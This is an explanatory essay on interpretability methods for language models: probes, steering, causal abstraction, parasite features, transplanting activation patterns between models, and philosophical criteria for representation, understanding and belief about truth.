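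Steering adds a chosen vector to the pattern. Adding −2 to y changes m + y from 1 to −1 for a true statement, so the model outputs "no". In normal operation, however, y is always 0 and carries no information, so it would be a mistake to conclude that y is the truth direction. Successful steering shows how later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model represents truth values along it.

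A probe and a steering experiment on this layer would show that the layer contains the truth value and that changing the layer controls the answer. Both findings are correct, but they concern different directions. They would support the claim that the model uses its representation of truth only if the same direction carried the information and had the effect.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests both at once. The researcher first writes a simple algorithm, called the high-level model, that could perform the task. Here it might compute a variable v, the truth value of the statement, and then answer "yes" or "no" according to v. Next, the researcher aligns v with part of the network's activation pattern. That part could be a single unit. In distributed alignment search, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, a program instead learns a rotation of the whole pattern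 and aligns v with a few of the rotated coordinates, so the vehicle is a subspace.

The test uses two inputs, a base and a source. Let h_b and h_s be their patterns, and suppose that v aligns with a single direction w of length 1. The researcher gives the base pattern the source's value along w:

h' = h_b + (w · (h_s − h_b)) w.

The network then continues from h'. The researcher makes the corresponding change in the high-level model by giving v the value it has for the source. If the base is true and the source is false, the high-level model now outputs "no", and the network should too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the two outputs match.

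This test is demanding because the change in the pattern depends on what the network encoded for the source, and the resulting answer has to match a prediction made in advance. However, the result depends on which alignments the researcher allows. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) chooses linear ones for the same reason that researchers use linear probes, which is that a later part of the system could easily read the information. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that matching answers do not by themselves show where the network represents each variable. To show that, the researcher also has to assign each high-level variable a separate part of the network.

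### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Some features may lie on curves or have other nonlinear formats, so a researcher might want to allow nonlinear alignments. But Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted alignment can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, which makes the test uninformative.

The main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same pattern in a layer, and that for every possible answer, some pattern in the layer would produce it. A sufficiently flexible alignment can then identify each base and source input and arrange its coordinates so that every swap produces a pattern leading to the answer the algorithm predicts. The alignment is in effect a lookup table, and it performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

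The researchers also showed that a program can learn such alignments. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a flexible nonlinear alignment, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in untrained language models with random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, an eight-layer alignment was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear alignments rose roughly along with the model's performance on the task.

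This contrast suggests requiring linear alignments, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that choice in general, since it assumes an answer to how networks encode information. They discuss two alternatives. One is to report accuracy together with the alignment's complexity, which brings back the unresolved debate about probes. The other is to test whether the alignment generalises. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the alignment's training data. Testing the same method on an untrained network is also a useful control, because any success there must come from the alignment.

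Even with a restricted alignment, more than one algorithm may fit the same network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should not expect one true decomposition of a network, because different levels of description serve different purposes, as descriptions of cells and organs do in biology. This is reasonable when the descriptions are compatible. But if one algorithm computes whether a statement is true before answering and another never does, the two contradict each other, and researchers need evidence to choose between them.

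### Parasite features

Linear alignments can fail too. In the invented model, let the new coordinates be x + y and x. This linear map is invertible, since subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers y. The coordinates are (1, 1) for a true base and (−1, −1) for a false source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (−1, 1), so x is still 1 and y is now −2. The model says "no", as the algorithm predicts. Swapping in the other direction makes y equal to 2 and the answer "yes". Every swap gives the predicted answer, although the model never uses x, because the alignment reads the truth value from x and writes it to y.

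In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove that linear alignments of this kind exist under fairly general conditions. The layer must have one direction that separates the two kinds of input and another that controls the output, and the patterns of each kind must lie close enough together along the first direction. Rotations are safer because they cannot stretch the pattern. In the invented model, the best rotation moves y by only 1, which brings m + y to zero but not past it. But if the output were slightly more sensitive, a rotation would work too.

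Llama-3.1-8B provides a realistic case. It solves over 99 per cent of two-digit additions, and a plausible algorithm for this task has a variable that records whether to carry a one. Swapping the variable's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not reliably produce this change, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could. That result might have looked like the discovery of the carry variable.

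Further tests suggested the opposite. One direction in the two-dimensional subspace separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. When the researchers removed the whole subspace, accuracy on ordinary additions fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1. They could also use the carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no method of addition requires. In subject-verb agreement, which the model they tested does perform, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects lined up with the one that controlled the verb.

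Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have compensated for the missing subspace, so the ablation is strong evidence but not proof. It is also hard to say in general when two directions are unrelated. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a similar illusion, in which a swap combines a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation might partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so the overlap alone does not show that the swap is misleading.

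For the truth claim, varying the question makes parasites less likely. Suppose half the prompts end with "Is this false?" instead. The pattern at the end of the statement cannot depend on the question, because the question comes later and the model cannot attend to later tokens. If the model uses a representation of truth, changing it from true to false should turn "yes" into "no" for the original question and "no" into "yes" for the new one. The alignment in the invented model can only push the answer towards "no", so it would fail this test. In general, the high-level model should make different predictions for the same change in different contexts.

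### Moving a pattern into another model

Even if a pattern affects a model's output, that effect may not show what the pattern means. Williams and colleagues note that researchers use "feature" for both a direction inside a model and the property it stands for, which blurs the difference between vehicle and content. An experiment that moved patterns between models shows why this difference matters.

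In August 2026, Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate activation patterns from one language model into those of another. Each translated pattern was compared with the second model's own patterns for 20 new questions, and counted as correct if it was closest to the one for the same question. Across three pairs of models that read text from left to right, 45 to 50 per cent of the translations were correct, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance.

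In the harder test, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted a translated pattern after a middle layer of the second model while it was completing the prompt "Answer:", without giving it the question as text. He then checked whether the pattern for the text it wrote was closest to the pattern for the original question. This happened in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, and never when the inserted pattern came from a different question. Both transfers into Mistral-7B failed, although the translated patterns had matched that model's own patterns just as well.

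The second model's text usually did not answer the question correctly. After a transfer of "What is the square of 9?", it wrote about the area of a triangle. After a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about the number of legs on animals. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the vehicle had been transferred but not its meaning. The examples could also mean that coarse content, such as "arithmetic" or "counting parts", was transferred and the specific question was lost.

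The evidence for any transfer is thin. The 23.3 per cent success rate represents only seven successes in 30 trials, and the corrected p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The trials were not fully independent, because they consisted of three runs of each of ten questions. AI agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper, directed by its only human author, who had set the criterion for success in advance. The failures with Mistral-7B are still a useful warning that similar patterns need not have similar effects.

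### Understanding, knowledge and belief

Suppose that every test succeeds, and a model does represent whether statements are true and uses this representation in its answers. Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that saying such a model knows or understands what is true often attributes abilities to it that the evidence does not cover. Wu grants that the representation has content and that the system reasons with it.

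The main example is a pair of systems with the same map of six places and the same search procedure, which finds the shortest route between any two places, including routes that nobody has asked about before. Each system then receives reports about a second region, stating whether each of the 15 possible connections exists. One system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps using the old map. No question about the first region could have revealed this difference, so a system can use one representation perfectly without being able to acquire another.

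Wu draws similar distinctions between other abilities, each of which needs its own evidence. A system may learn a new rule when someone states it but fail to work it out from examples. It may learn from examples that others choose but be unable to choose informative ones itself. It may also learn something and then lose it when its memory is reset.

Wu applies this to Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on moves from Othello games. They found that its activations encoded the state of the board, and that changing the encoded board changed the moves it predicted, even for boards that no legal game could reach. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took this as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. According to Wu, the experiments support the claim that the model represents the board and uses it to predict moves, but they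 don't show whether the trained model could learn the rules of another game from examples.

The argument shows only that one ability does not logically guarantee another. In practice, using a map well may still be some evidence of being able to make one, as Wu allows. Wu also defends attributing untested abilities to a system when its mechanism is known. For example, if a system searches an accurate map with a procedure that provably finds the shortest route, we can trust it on untested routes.

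The same caution applies to belief. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed will say so if asked, take another road and warn a friend. A state that affects only a model's answers to "Is this true?" has far fewer effects, even if it represents truth. To call it a belief, one would want evidence that the same state also guides the model's plans and its inferences from the statement. This distinction matters for detecting lies, since a lie is usually something the speaker believes to be false. Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question whether today's models have the cognitive states that lying requires. Knowledge requires more than belief, because a model can represent a statement as true by luck or for a bad reason.

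### Harding's criteria and the evidence each claim needs

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for judging whether part of a language model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the part must be capable of misrepresenting the property. The first two criteria resemble Freiesleben's conditions of coactivation and functional role, and Lampinen and colleagues adopt a similar standard.

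The invented layer meets the first criterion for truth, because x carries the truth value, but fails the second. The third is the hardest to test in any model. Suppose a state that normally accompanies true statements also occurs with a popular misconception, and the model then answers "yes". The state may misrepresent the statement as true, or it may correctly represent it as widely repeated. Adding evidence against the misconception to the prompt would help distinguish these possibilities, because it should change a representation of truth but does not make the statement any less widely repeated.

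Many claims about learned states require fewer than all three criteria, and some require more. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each kind of claim about truth. The last row covers the more specific claim that the layer also records which statement is true when a prompt contains several.

| Claim | What it says about the layer | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Its patterns carry information about whether the statement is true. | A probe predicts truth for new statements, including popular misconceptions and obscure truths, and on topics absent from its training data. |
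| Usable | A later layer could easily extract this information. | A probe as simple as the later layer's own first step succeeds, and does much worse on random labels. |
| Used | The information affects what the model does. | Changing only the part that carries the information changes the answers as predicted, in several contexts, and further checks make a parasite feature unlikely. |
| Able to misrepresent | The layer can be wrong about whether a statement is true. | There is an independent reason to take truth as the standard. In some cases the state has the wrong value, the model acts on it, and no other content explains the case better. |
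| Structured | The layer records which statement is true and which is false. | Changing the truth value of one statement leaves the others as they were, and this also works for combinations left out when fitting the method. |
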